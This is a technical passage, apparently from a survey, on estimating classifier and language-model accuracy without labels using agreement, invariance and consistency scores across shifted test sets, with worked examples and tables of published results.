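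Relying on confidence also makes EI easier to shift without changing accuracy. Doubling all of a model's raw class scores raises its EI but leaves every prediction the same. With two classes, for example, it turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. Some training methods have a similar effect. Label smoothing, for instance, discourages a network from giving any class a probability near 1. The trend held even though some of the 150 models were trained this way, so the problem is probably modest for ordinary classifiers. It could be serious if a supplier knew that buyers were ranking models by EI.

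EI also gives a perfect score of 1 to a classifier that answers "cat" to everything with full confidence. Tu and colleagues therefore also check whether a model's predictions are spread over the classes in realistic proportions. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 label-free scores in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* and found that those combining confidence with the spread of predictions generally did best. These combined scores can be misleading when one class really does dominate the test set, as in a folder that contains only cats.

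### Ranking models and following one model

All the correlations so far compare many models on one test set, so they can help with choosing a model. Deng, Gould and Zheng also held the model fixed and compared test sets. They used ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the ordinary validation images at five severities. Across these sets, the Pearson correlation between EI and accuracy was above 0.93 for each of three networks and above 0.90 for three more.

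A hospital needs this second relationship to estimate its own classifier's accuracy on new scans. Neither relationship implies the other. Suppose model A has an EI of 0.7 and an accuracy of 82% on clear scans, and 0.5 and 62% on blurry ones. Model B has an EI of 0.8 and an accuracy of 80% on clear scans, and 0.6 and 60% on blurry ones. EI correctly shows that each model does worse on blurry scans, but it ranks B above A on both sets even though A is more accurate on both.

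Another label-free score, meta-distribution energy, seems to have this problem in practice. It is based on a model's raw class scores. *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (2024) used it to estimate accuracy on four shifted versions of CIFAR-10, with an average error of 1.8 points, compared with 5.9 to 9.0 points for six other methods. But when *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to rank 57 models on the same four sets, its Spearman correlation with accuracy was negative every time, from −0.30 to −0.52. Reversing the ranking wouldn't be a safe fix, because the correlation was positive on some other datasets.

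The evidence that EI can track one model's accuracy across test sets is also narrower than the evidence that it can rank models. The ImageNet-C sets are all made from the same photographs, and more severe corruption usually lowers both accuracy and agreement. Deng and colleagues fitted lines for single models only to corrupted images, and a line fitted to noisy and blurred photographs might not suit new scans, which may come from a different machine or different patients.

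Models can also be ranked by their accuracy on the original labelled test set, which requires no new data and often predicts which models will do better on shifted data. Deng and colleagues didn't include this method among the six alternatives to EI they tested, so their results don't show that EI is better for choosing a model than the published ImageNet scores. Tu and colleagues give a reason to think it sometimes is. In their collection, accuracy on ordinary images was a relatively poor predictor of accuracy on ImageNet-R, partly because vision-language models didn't follow the same trend as the other models.

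### What a correlation of 0.93 leaves open

As with Ok and colleagues' flip rates, the wide range of models helps to produce a high correlation. Suppose most models in a study have accuracies between 20% and 80%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 on the logit scale. If EI has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on that scale, the standard deviation around the fitted line is

0.7 × √(1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.26.

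To convert this error to percentage points, we multiply it by a(1 − a), the slope at accuracy a. The typical error is therefore about 6 points for a model near 50% accuracy and 4 points for one near 80%. With errors of this size, a hospital could detect that its classifier had dropped from 90% accuracy to 60%, but not to 87%.

The same scatter makes it hard to choose between similar models. If it is normally distributed and equally wide everywhere, EI should pick the better of two models about as often as this:

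| Accuracies of the two models | Chance that the better one has the higher EI |
|---|---|
| 78% and 68% | 90% |
| 78% and 73% | 76% |
| 78% and 76% | 61% |

Among models with accuracies between 75% and 80%, the correlation would fall to about 0.3. This estimate is calculated from assumed figures, and related models may share quirks that make them easier to compare.

Spearman's correlation is less sensitive than R squared to a few extreme models, and the logit scale doesn't affect it. Yu and colleagues scored models on the photographs in OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, with a method that uses the size of the softmax outputs. R squared was 0.91, but Spearman's correlation was only 0.48, because several very inaccurate models accounted for most of the apparent fit.

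A milder version of this appears on Deng and colleagues' two hardest test sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Blur, where 83 of the models scored below 20%. Most of the models trained only on ImageNet clustered at the bottom, while those trained on more data spread out along a line. Because of that line, Pearson's correlation stayed above 0.88, but Spearman's fell as low as 0.70. Part of the high Pearson correlation comes from the gap between the two groups.

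### Departures from the trend

Deng and colleagues looked separately at 14 ResNet-50 networks trained on heavily altered images. These followed the general trend on the ordinary images and on ImageNet-R, but not on ImageNet-A. Three ResNet-50s trained on more real images followed the trend on all three sets.

These networks probably make many of the same mistakes as the ResNet-50 used to select ImageNet-A's photographs, so their accuracy there is artificially low for reasons that rotating the images wouldn't reveal. Deng and colleagues also suspect that how the hard sets were built affects the results. Alternatively, training on altered images may raise a network's agreement more than its accuracy, which would be a problem for any model deliberately trained to be consistent. With 14 networks of one design, it is hard to distinguish between these explanations.

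Deng and colleagues didn't test networks designed to be insensitive to rotation. If such a network gives the same output for an image and its rotated copy, p and p_t are equal, and EI is just p. The average EI is then the average confidence, which did poorly on shifted sets when they tested it alone. Greyscale copies might still be informative for these networks. The ImageNet test sets also didn't include photographs from different parts of the world, a shift known to affect accuracy.

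### Neighbourhood invariance

Ng and colleagues later renamed their smoothness score "neighbourhood invariance". It is the share of an image's altered copies that receive the most common predicted label, so it ignores the model's confidence. They tested it on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and similar image sets or on pictures of digits. The table compares neighbourhood invariance, under three ways of altering the images, with average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC sets a confidence threshold on labelled data, then estimates accuracy as the share of new images on which the model's confidence exceeds it.

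| Score | R squared | Mean absolute error (points) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share, RandAugment | 0.892 | 3.97 | 0.650 |
| Modal share, flips and crops | 0.361 | 6.03 | 0.107 |
| Modal share, erased patches | 0.303 | 5.97 | 0.107 |
| ATC (maximum softmax) | 0.629 | 4.38 | 0.578 |

RandAugment applies random combinations of image changes such as rotation, shearing and colour shifts. With it, modal share ranks about 82% of model pairs correctly, against 55% with flips and crops, which is barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The choice of transformation therefore matters more than the choice between agreement and confidence. Flips and crops are common in training, so many networks may be stable under them whether or not they are accurate.

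The error of 3.97 points isn't quite label-free. To convert modal share into accuracy for a model trained on one dataset, Ng and colleagues fitted a line to models trained on other datasets, using those models' true accuracies on the target test set. Measuring those accuracies requires labels for the target set, and anyone who has these labels could simply measure the new model's accuracy. ATC didn't use these labels, and its error was only 0.4 points larger. The ranking results are more useful, because ranking doesn't require a fitted line.

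Ng and colleagues also tested text classifiers, altering the inputs by replacing words or translating the text into another language and back. For RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, R squared reached 0.97 on product reviews. They had trained many of these models on data with some labels replaced by random ones, which they say most of their experiments needed to get a wide enough range of accuracies. A wider range also tends to raise the correlation. On clinical notes, which were very different from the training data, replacing words at random gave a Kendall's tau of 0.01, while more careful alterations still gave about 0.5.

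One altered copy per input ranked models on toy reviews nearly as well as 100 copies did. This makes sense because the noise in each input's score largely averages out across 2,000 reviews. A doctor checking a model's prediction on a single scan can't average across scans and would need more copies. Stronger alterations improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse.

### Results beyond ImageNet

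*ODP-Bench* gives the broadest test of neighbourhood invariance so far, on 27 sets of images. For each set, Yu and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation between the scores and accuracies of models with different designs. The table gives some of the results, with ATC for comparison.

| Test set | Images | Neighbourhood invariance | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | objects on unfamiliar backgrounds | 0.93 | 0.97 |
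| ImageNet-R | paintings and other renditions | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| FMoW | satellite images from new times and regions | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue slides from another hospital | −0.51 | 0.30 |
| RxRx1 | cells from new laboratory batches | −0.54 | 0.98 |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays of ill women | −0.79 | 0.05 |

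The correlation between neighbourhood invariance and accuracy was above 0.7 on 15 of the 27 test sets and negative on four. On ImageNet-A, neighbourhood invariance was the only one of ten methods to exceed 0.7. The methods based on confidence did badly there, perhaps because the photographs were chosen for having fooled a classifier. But neighbourhood invariance ranked models backwards on all three sets of biological images in the table.

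The CheXpert test set is deliberately difficult. It contains only ill women, a group on which earlier work had found that models do worst. The right answer is always "ill", so a model that calls every woman healthy could be perfectly consistent and always wrong. Yu and colleagues blame shortcuts in the training data. In a similar dataset of faces, most blond people in the training data are women, and models learn to confidently call blond men "not blond". Neighbourhood invariance had a correlation of 0.03 with accuracy on blond men.

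Giving every test image the same correct answer isn't enough to cause the failure. When Yu and colleagues tested models on one category at a time from PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.85. PACS has no strong shortcut of this kind. The figures for blond men and ill women are less certain than they look, because each comes from 30 models of only six kinds (two network designs, each with three kinds of pretraining), with five random seeds per kind.

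On ImageNet-C and a smaller version of it, neighbourhood invariance ranked models less well as the corruption became more severe. This is a weakness because people most need a label-free estimate when the shift is large. However, the results on NICO++ show that neighbourhood invariance can still rank models well under a large shift.

*ODP-Bench* tested ten methods, *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* tested 12 and *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* tested seven, but none of them included EI. It is therefore still unknown how many points off EI's accuracy estimates would be, on average, on unfamiliar data. Of the scores tested, neighbourhood invariance is the most similar to EI, but EI also uses confidence, which might help on sets such as RxRx1, where ATC did very well.

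### Object detection and segmentation

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, so two outputs can partly agree. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) describes a score computed by changing the network instead of the image. The method randomly switches off some of the detector's internal features, pairs the new boxes with the old ones and averages their IoU. Boxes tended to move more in environments where the detector was less accurate, so the score can be used to estimate accuracy in an environment without labels.

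In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well the bounding boxes from different altered versions of an image overlap. On two datasets, including one of street scenes, they report over 90% congruence between their score and three measures that require labels.

Agreement between boxes can also be a sign of lower accuracy. Detectors propose many overlapping boxes and then discard most of them. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) found that detectors whose discarded boxes closely matched the final ones tended to be less accurate. Its explanation is that such a detector keeps focusing on a region with no object in it. The score for this match uses a single unaltered image and had no correlation with box stability, so the two seem to measure different things.

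Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, for example to mark the cell nuclei in a microscope image. In *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) applied the EI formula to each pixel. They worried that confidence might be badly calibrated on new data, so they also tested a version that counts only whether the pixel's class changed.

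Both versions ignore pixels that are background in both outputs. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and a model marks 100 of them as nucleus before the image is altered and 100 afterwards, with 80 in common. The label changed for 40 pixels, so agreement over the whole image is 99.6%. But 120 pixels are marked as nucleus in at least one output, and the outputs agree on 80 of those, or 67%. Without this restriction, a model that found almost no nuclei would look almost perfectly stable.

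Talks and colleagues mostly added random noise to the images or switched off internal features, and a broad range of strengths of these changes worked. Their rankings correlated strongly with true performance on nuclei, cells and mitochondria, and reproduced the average ranking of the entries in ToothFairy, a competition to segment dental scans, without using its test labels. The method only ranks models, and Talks and colleagues do not claim that its score equals a model's accuracy.

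## Language models: reordered options and paraphrased questions

Whether agreement correlates with accuracy in language models depends partly on what a study counts as one data point. A correlation across questions means a model is right more often on questions where its answers agree, while a correlation across models means more consistent models are more accurate. Some studies count one model's result on one test as a point, in which case a correlation may only mean that hard tests lower both agreement and accuracy.

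### Every order of the options

Goliakova and colleagues tested ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 17 multiple-choice tasks, using every possible order of the options, which takes 120 runs for a five-option question. Eight of the models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the other two were small models from DeepSeek's R1 family. The tasks included ARC-Challenge, 12 MMLU subjects and Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. The researchers took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer instead of having the model write one out.

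They then calculated the flip rate from a few orders at a time and checked how well it predicted accuracy on the original order. Each of the 170 points was one model on one task.

| Orders used for the flip rate | R squared with the flip rate over all orders | R squared with accuracy on the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic rotations | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| As many random orders as there are options | 0.94 | 0.90 |
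| Original and reversed | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Two random orders | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the 170 results. The typical error around the fitted line is then 15 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 5 points, with the cyclic rotations, and more than 10 points with the two random orders.

The random pair probably did so badly because a random reordering can leave some options in place. The number of orders can't explain it, because the original and reversed orders are also just a pair. Reversing four options moves all of them, but only nine of the 23 possible rearrangements do, and six swap just two options. If two orders differ only in which option is C and which is D, a model that favours A will rarely flip, while one that favours D will flip often. The flip rate then depends on which letter a model favours as well as how strongly.

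Comparing a model's answers under two option orders detects every changed answer on Winogrande, which has only two possible orders, but misses some changes on four-option tasks. Plotting both kinds of task together therefore weakens the correlation between agreement and accuracy.

Goliakova and colleagues used the same pair of random orders throughout, so the figure of 0.51 comes from a single draw, and another pair might have done much better. When they drew 100 random pairs for each task except Winogrande, the flip rate was one of the two measures that varied most from pair to pair. If only two runs are possible, reversing the options is therefore a better choice than shuffling them.

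The paper compares nine measures, but seven of them need the answer key:

- average accuracy over the orders
- accuracy after PriDe, a correction for a model's preference for certain letters
- strong accuracy, which gives more credit to right answers that survive reordering
- worst accuracy, which counts a question only if the model gets it right in every order
- the sensitivity gap, which is the share of questions the model gets right in at least one order minus the share it gets right in all of them
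- the probability the model assigns to the correct option
- the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

Most of these metrics track accuracy better than the flip rate does, as expected, because they are partly calculated from accuracy. The paper recommends worst accuracy to capture both accuracy and flips, but this metric requires labels. The only label-free alternative to the flip rate is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. Its R squared with accuracy was about 0.68, and adding more option orders didn't improve it.

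### How pooling tasks can create a correlation

Model size can't explain much of Goliakova and colleagues' result, because all ten models were about the same size. Task difficulty could explain most of it. Every model did worse on some subjects, such as high-school maths, and a model with low confidence in its answer is also more likely to change it when the options are reordered.

The table shows how far this could go, using four imaginary models on three tasks.

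| Model | Easy: accuracy (%) | Easy: flip rate (%) | Medium: accuracy (%) | Medium: flip rate (%) | Hard: accuracy (%) | Hard: flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 14 | 74 | 34 | 54 | 54 |
| B | 94 | 6 | 74 | 26 | 54 | 46 |
| C | 86 | 14 | 66 | 34 | 46 | 54 |
| D | 86 | 6 | 66 | 26 | 46 | 46 |

Over all 12 results, flip rate and accuracy have a correlation of −0.94 (R squared 0.89), about the same as for the cyclic rotations, but within each task the correlation is exactly zero. A buyer who chose D over A because D flips less would lose eight points of accuracy on every task.

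In this example, any one model's flip rate rises from task to task by exactly as much as its accuracy falls, so someone who had calibrated the flip rate for model A could use it to estimate A's accuracy on a new task. A pooled R squared doesn't show whether a score can be used to compare tasks, models or both.

The SCORE results on MMLU-Pro compare models on a single test. Across the five models listed earlier, accuracy correlates at 0.93 with agreement across option orders and at 0.96 with agreement across prompts. Differences in task difficulty can't explain these correlations because every model took the same test. Model size might, since the models range from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters and parameter count alone would predict most of their ranking.

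*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos et al., 2025) describes a case where agreement does not track accuracy within one test. Models answered 1,273 five-option questions from US medical licensing exams, each in 26 versions. Some versions shuffled the options, some replaced a wrong option with "none of the above", and some paired the correct option with a single wrong one. On the original questions, MedLlama3, a small medical model, scored close to GPT-4o.

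GPT-4o was much more consistent than MedLlama3. About 14% of GPT-4o's right answers became wrong in at least one other version of the question. MedLlama3's original accuracy was more than 50 points higher than the share of questions it got right in every version. This follows from the paper's adjusted score, which multiplies accuracy by one minus that gap and was less than half of MedLlama3's accuracy. MedLlama3 therefore flipped on more than half of the questions, since it got them right in the original version and wrong in another.

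An estimate based on flips would rank MedLlama3 far below GPT-4o and so be badly wrong about the test score. It might still predict accuracy on new questions better than the test score does. Cavalin and colleagues mention leaked test questions and lucky guesses as reasons to distrust high scores, and either could explain why a model answers exam questions correctly only in their original form.

### Questions that invite a misconception

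The evidence on paraphrased questions is older and much less favourable. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. They generated paraphrases automatically, filtered them with a paraphrase detector, and removed the remaining bad ones by hand, which left 3,962.

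The models answered in their own words, so the researchers needed a way to decide whether two answers agreed. They tried several measures of agreement and correlated each with two measures of accuracy. One counts words shared with reference answers, and the other, BLEURT, is a trained model that scores how close an answer is to a reference. The table gives Spearman correlations across questions for a single model, OPT-2.7B, an open model from Meta, so neither model size nor differences between tests could produce a correlation.

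| How the study compared two answers | Correlation with word-overlap accuracy | Correlation with BLEURT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgement | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Whether one answer implies the other | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Paraphrase detector | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Shared words | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Shared names | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Nearly all the correlations are negative, so consistent answers were, if anything, slightly less accurate. TruthfulQA is a hard test for self-agreement, because a model that has learned a misconception will tend to repeat it however the question is worded. The accuracy measures are also crude and correlate at only 0.48 with each other, so even a good consistency score would be unlikely to correlate strongly with both.

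The correlation between agreement and accuracy across the models in this study depends on a single model. Across the four OPT models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the Pearson correlation between agreement (using the paraphrase detector) and word-overlap accuracy is −0.93, because the larger models gave more consistent answers but repeated more misconceptions. Adding GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and scored much higher on both measures, changes the correlation to 0.76, and model size could explain either result.

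Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, tested eight models on TruthfulQA with new paraphrases and concluded that consistency and accuracy are independent. Their figures for single questions don't quite support this. For text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, a consistency score based on entropy correlated at 0.11 with word-overlap accuracy but at 0.44 with BLEURT. The paper also reports a positive correlation between the score and people's judgements of consistency, so the 0.44 presumably means that consistent answers were more accurate. The two accuracy measures correlated at only 0.41 with each other.

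Across the eight models, agreement and accuracy are again negatively correlated, at −0.47 for word overlap and −0.77 for BLEURT. The two smallest models had the highest accuracy on both measures and the lowest agreement. This study also sampled the answers to the paraphrases at random, so some of the disagreement comes from sampling rather than wording.

Both studies give some evidence that the link is stronger in better models. Counting only accurate answers raised agreement on the paraphrase detector from 62% to 72% for GPT-3 and from 54% to 60% for text-davinci-003, but lowered it by about five points for the largest OPT model in each study.

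### Predicting which answers are right

In *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) found a clearer link between consistency and accuracy on simple factual questions. They took 14,267 questions in 16 categories, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, and wrote three to ten rewordings of each category's template by hand, so that "What is Stevie Cameron's occupation?" became "What job does Stevie Cameron do?" Five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters answered without random sampling. They measured consistency as the average similarity between the answers' numerical representations, so "politician" and "German politician" counted as partly agreeing.

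The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. The table shows how often the regression's predictions were right for Flan-UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters. The last column leaves out the categories where Flan-UL2 answered at most 10% of questions correctly.

| Information used | All categories (%) | Easier categories (%) |
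|---|---|---|
| None (always predict "wrong") | 87.4 | 69.6 |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 88.6 | 75.3 |
| Agreement across ten samples of one wording | 89.2 | 76.9 |
| Both kinds of agreement | 90.2 | 78.1 |
| Both, plus category and popularity of the subject | 91.5 | 82.9 |

On the full set, a regression on agreement across paraphrases barely beats always predicting "wrong", and agreement across repeated samples of the original question does slightly better. The gain is larger in the easier categories, where the regression makes almost a fifth fewer errors than always predicting "wrong". The regression isn't label-free, because it was fitted to labelled questions from the same dataset. Its results show how well agreement could predict correctness if a labelled reference set very similar to the new questions were available.

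Each data point here is a question, and the regressions are separate for each model, so model size can't produce the link between consistency and accuracy. Rabinovich and colleagues also report results within categories, which differences in difficulty between categories can't explain. Among questions about capitals, a rise of one standard deviation in consistency multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.7, with the subject's popularity and the agreement across samples held fixed. That would raise a 50% chance of a right answer to 73%. For questions about sports, the same rise multiplied the odds by 1.8. (The paper calls these figures coefficients, but their confidence intervals fit odds ratios.)

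This is much better evidence than the same paper's graph of category averages for Flan-T5-XXL, which also slopes upward. Questions about colours and sports have few plausible answers, so even careless answers will often match each other and sometimes be right. This alone could create the whole pattern among categories. Religion is an exception, since it also has few plausible answers but the models were often consistently wrong.

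Across models, however, higher accuracy seems to go with lower consistency. MPT-Instruct2 and GPT-NeoX were the most accurate of the five models on average, but were less consistent than the other three. Agreement could therefore help a user decide which of a model's answers to check, but mislead a user choosing between models.

### Sensitivity to negated facts

Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report a strong match between a labelled benchmark and a label-free score that measures sensitivity to negation rather than self-agreement. They took 1,000 opening sentences from Wikipedia and inserted "not" after the first "is", "was" or "were", producing sentences such as "April is not the fourth month of the year". They then measured how far the model's probability for each sentence fell. A model with accurate factual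 knowledge should assign a much lower probability to the false version, so a larger drop is better.

The score rose with accuracy on TriviaQA across many models, especially those without instruction tuning. Larger models tended to do better on both measures, so size alone could produce the trend. The method also gets some information about the right answer from its source, because it assumes that most of the original sentences are true. That assumption is reasonable for Wikipedia but, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, less so for fan fiction.

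Two models that fall off the trend show how the score can fail. Cohere's command model did well on TriviaQA but often gave the same answer when "not" was added to a question. For example, it answered "Fish" both when asked what type of creature a sterlet is and when asked what type it is not. OpenAI's small text-ada-001 nearly always changed its answer when "not" was added, but it got few TriviaQA questions right.

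The paper does include one irrelevant transformation. The researchers forced a break between tokens, the chunks in which language models read text, after every fifth character without changing the text itself. Models trained with more computation tended to change their predictions less. The paper compares this invariance with training computation instead of accuracy, so it provides no direct evidence that invariance predicts accuracy. Its other benchmark comparison again uses a relevant change, replacing the earlier sentences of a passage. Models that did better on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from its full context, changed their predictions more.

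### Larger and newer models

All the models in these paraphrase studies are now obsolete. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues come closest to repeating the work on larger models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested 34 models. Consistency and accuracy correlated at 0.79 across the models with more than 15 billion parameters, but at −0.51 across the smaller ones.

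The negative figure probably arises because six of the smaller models all pick the same option number every time, which would explain why their accuracies are almost identical on every benchmark, including 22% on ARC-Challenge and 27% on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. Lunardi and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the options in their original order, so such a model would look perfectly consistent despite its low accuracy.

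The positive correlation is more encouraging for anyone choosing among capable models, but it comes from only eight or nine of them, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The most accurate models in this group also tend to be the largest, so size could again explain much of the correlation.

Faghih and colleagues found that newer models' overall accuracy usually changed little between paraphrases, but a model could switch between right and wrong on more than 23% of questions. Models often got at least one paraphrase right, which suggests that they had the knowledge but the wording affected whether they used it. A switch may therefore mark a question that the model can answer in some form, while rewording is less likely to fix a wrong answer that stays the same across paraphrases.

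The broadest recent evidence on option order is Ok and colleagues' study, but it also pools benchmarks, so it has the same problem as the 170 results above.

No one seems to have published a replication of any of this on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Goliakova and colleagues included two models trained on R1's reasoning, but took their answers from the probabilities of the option letters, so the models could not reason before answering. A proper replication would need harder questions than most of these benchmarks contain. The best model in Lunardi and colleagues' study already scored 94% on ARC-Challenge, so better models could differ only slightly in accuracy on it.

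## Converting agreement into an accuracy figure under distribution shift

A hospital whose classifier has 80% self-agreement on new scans needs labeled data to learn a rule for converting that figure into an accuracy estimate.

### A line through labelled reference sets

The simplest rule is a regression. The hospital runs its classifier on several labelled reference sets, records the self-agreement and accuracy on each, and fits a straight line through the points. Suppose self-agreement on three reference sets is 95%, 85% and 75%, and accuracy is 92%, 80% and 68%. All three points lie on the line

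accuracy = 1.2 × self-agreement − 22,

with both in per cent, so a self-agreement of 80% on the new scans gives an estimated accuracy of 74%.

This assumes that a given level of self-agreement corresponds to the same accuracy on the new scans as on the reference sets. That may be roughly true if the reference sets are blurry scans and the new scans are a little blurrier. But suppose the classifier has learned to diagnose pneumonia from a mark that one hospital's portable machine leaves on its scans. At a hospital whose machines leave that mark on every scan, the classifier might diagnose everyone with pneumonia. Rotating the scans slightly wouldn't change its answers, so self-agreement would be near 100% and the line would give an accuracy of about 98%.

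Yu and colleagues argue in their survey that some assumption about the type and size of the shift is unavoidable. When a regression line is used to convert agreement into accuracy, the choice of reference sets determines that assumption. The number of sets also matters, because 100,000 scans from each of three hospitals still give only three points. A user can test the line by fitting it to all but one of the reference sets and predicting the accuracy on the one left out. This shows how well the line predicts accuracy on another set of the same general kind.

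Blurring or darkening labelled images is an easy way to make more reference sets, since the labels stay correct. Deng and colleagues' single-model lines for EI came from such images. But label-free scores may work better on artificial damage than on natural shifts. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu and colleagues found that nine of ten label-free scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with accuracy on corrupted versions of two CIFAR datasets, but none reached 0.7 on either of two sets of wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera locations. This is a reason to distrust a line fitted only to blurred and noisy images, although the correlations compare models and so don't directly test a line fitted to one model.

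### Agreement on the line, step by step

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang et al., 2022) introduced a way to estimate accuracy without labelled reference sets from other shifts. The method needs labelled data from the original source, unlabelled data from the new one, and several models.

Miller and colleagues found that if we plot many models' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the old, the points often fall close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. We could use that line to work out a model's new accuracy from its old accuracy, but fitting it requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues built on this finding by noticing that agreement between pairs of neural networks, which can be measured without labels, often follows almost the same line.

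The line is straightest on the probit scale. The probit of a percentage, written Φ⁻¹, is the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1, and that of 90% is 1.28. Like the logit scale, the probit scale spreads out percentages near 0% and 100%.

The simpler version of the method has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on the old data, using its labels.
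2. For every pair of models, measure how often the two give the same answer on the old data and on the new data.
3. Convert these agreement rates to probits and fit a line, Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b.
4. Put each model's old accuracy into the same line to get its new accuracy, Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

Here is an invented example with three models.

| Pair | Old agreement (%) | New agreement (%) | Old probit | New probit |
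|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 92 | 77.8 | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| A and C | 88 | 71.1 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| B and C | 84 | 65.4 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The line through these points has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5. If model A was right on 90% of the old data, the probit of its accuracy on the new data is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.5, or 0.65, which converts back to about 74%. This estimate is fairly sensitive to the fit, and an intercept of −0.6 would lower it to 71%.

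This version uses a model's agreements only to help find the line. Baek and colleagues' better version, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair lies above or below it. Suppose A and B were both right on 90% of the old data, but their new agreement is 75% instead of 77.8%. ALine-D computes the gap, in probits, between the pair's average accuracy and its agreement on the old data, and assumes that the gap on the new data is the slope times this. That lowers the estimate of the pair's average new accuracy from 74% to 71%. Each pair gives one equation, and with at least three models we can solve for every model's accuracy by least squares.

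### Errors of one or two points, and a lean upwards

Baek and colleagues tested the method on 50 networks for ImageNet and at least 150 for each of the other datasets. The table gives the average error in percentage points. "Line only" is the four-step version, and "plain agreement" uses the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate. ATC is the thresholded-confidence method described earlier.

| New data | ALine-D | Line only | ATC | Plain agreement |
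|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 2.57 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
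| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

At a true accuracy of 80%, an average error of 2 points is about what you would get from labelling 250 randomly chosen images. An error of 5 points corresponds to only about 40. The method is therefore very useful on most of these datasets but not much use on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. ALine-D still beat its rivals on Camelyon17, but on iWildCam, estimating accuracy from the model's average confidence gave a slightly smaller error (4.46 points), contrary to Baek and colleagues' claim that ALine-D did better on both.

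ATC is nearly as good on several datasets and needs only the model under test. But it predicts badly for models with low accuracy on the new data, which are the ones a buyer most needs to identify. ALine-D did about as well on low-accuracy models as on high-accuracy ones.

The agreement and accuracy lines differ, and the gap between them shows whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. Baek and colleagues give the slope and intercept of both lines, so we can calculate the new accuracy each implies for a model with an old accuracy of 80%.

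| New data | From the accuracy line (%) | From the agreement line (%) | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 2.0 |
| Fog | 68.2 | 68.9 | 0.7 |
| Snow | 63.8 | 64.8 | 1.0 |
| FMoW | 73.8 | 75.2 | 1.4 |

The agreement line overestimates accuracy in all six cases. Baek and colleagues found a significant difference in slope only for CIFAR-10.2, but a difference in intercept also shifts the estimate. The overestimates are small, and we would expect them if networks share a few more errors on the new data than on the old.

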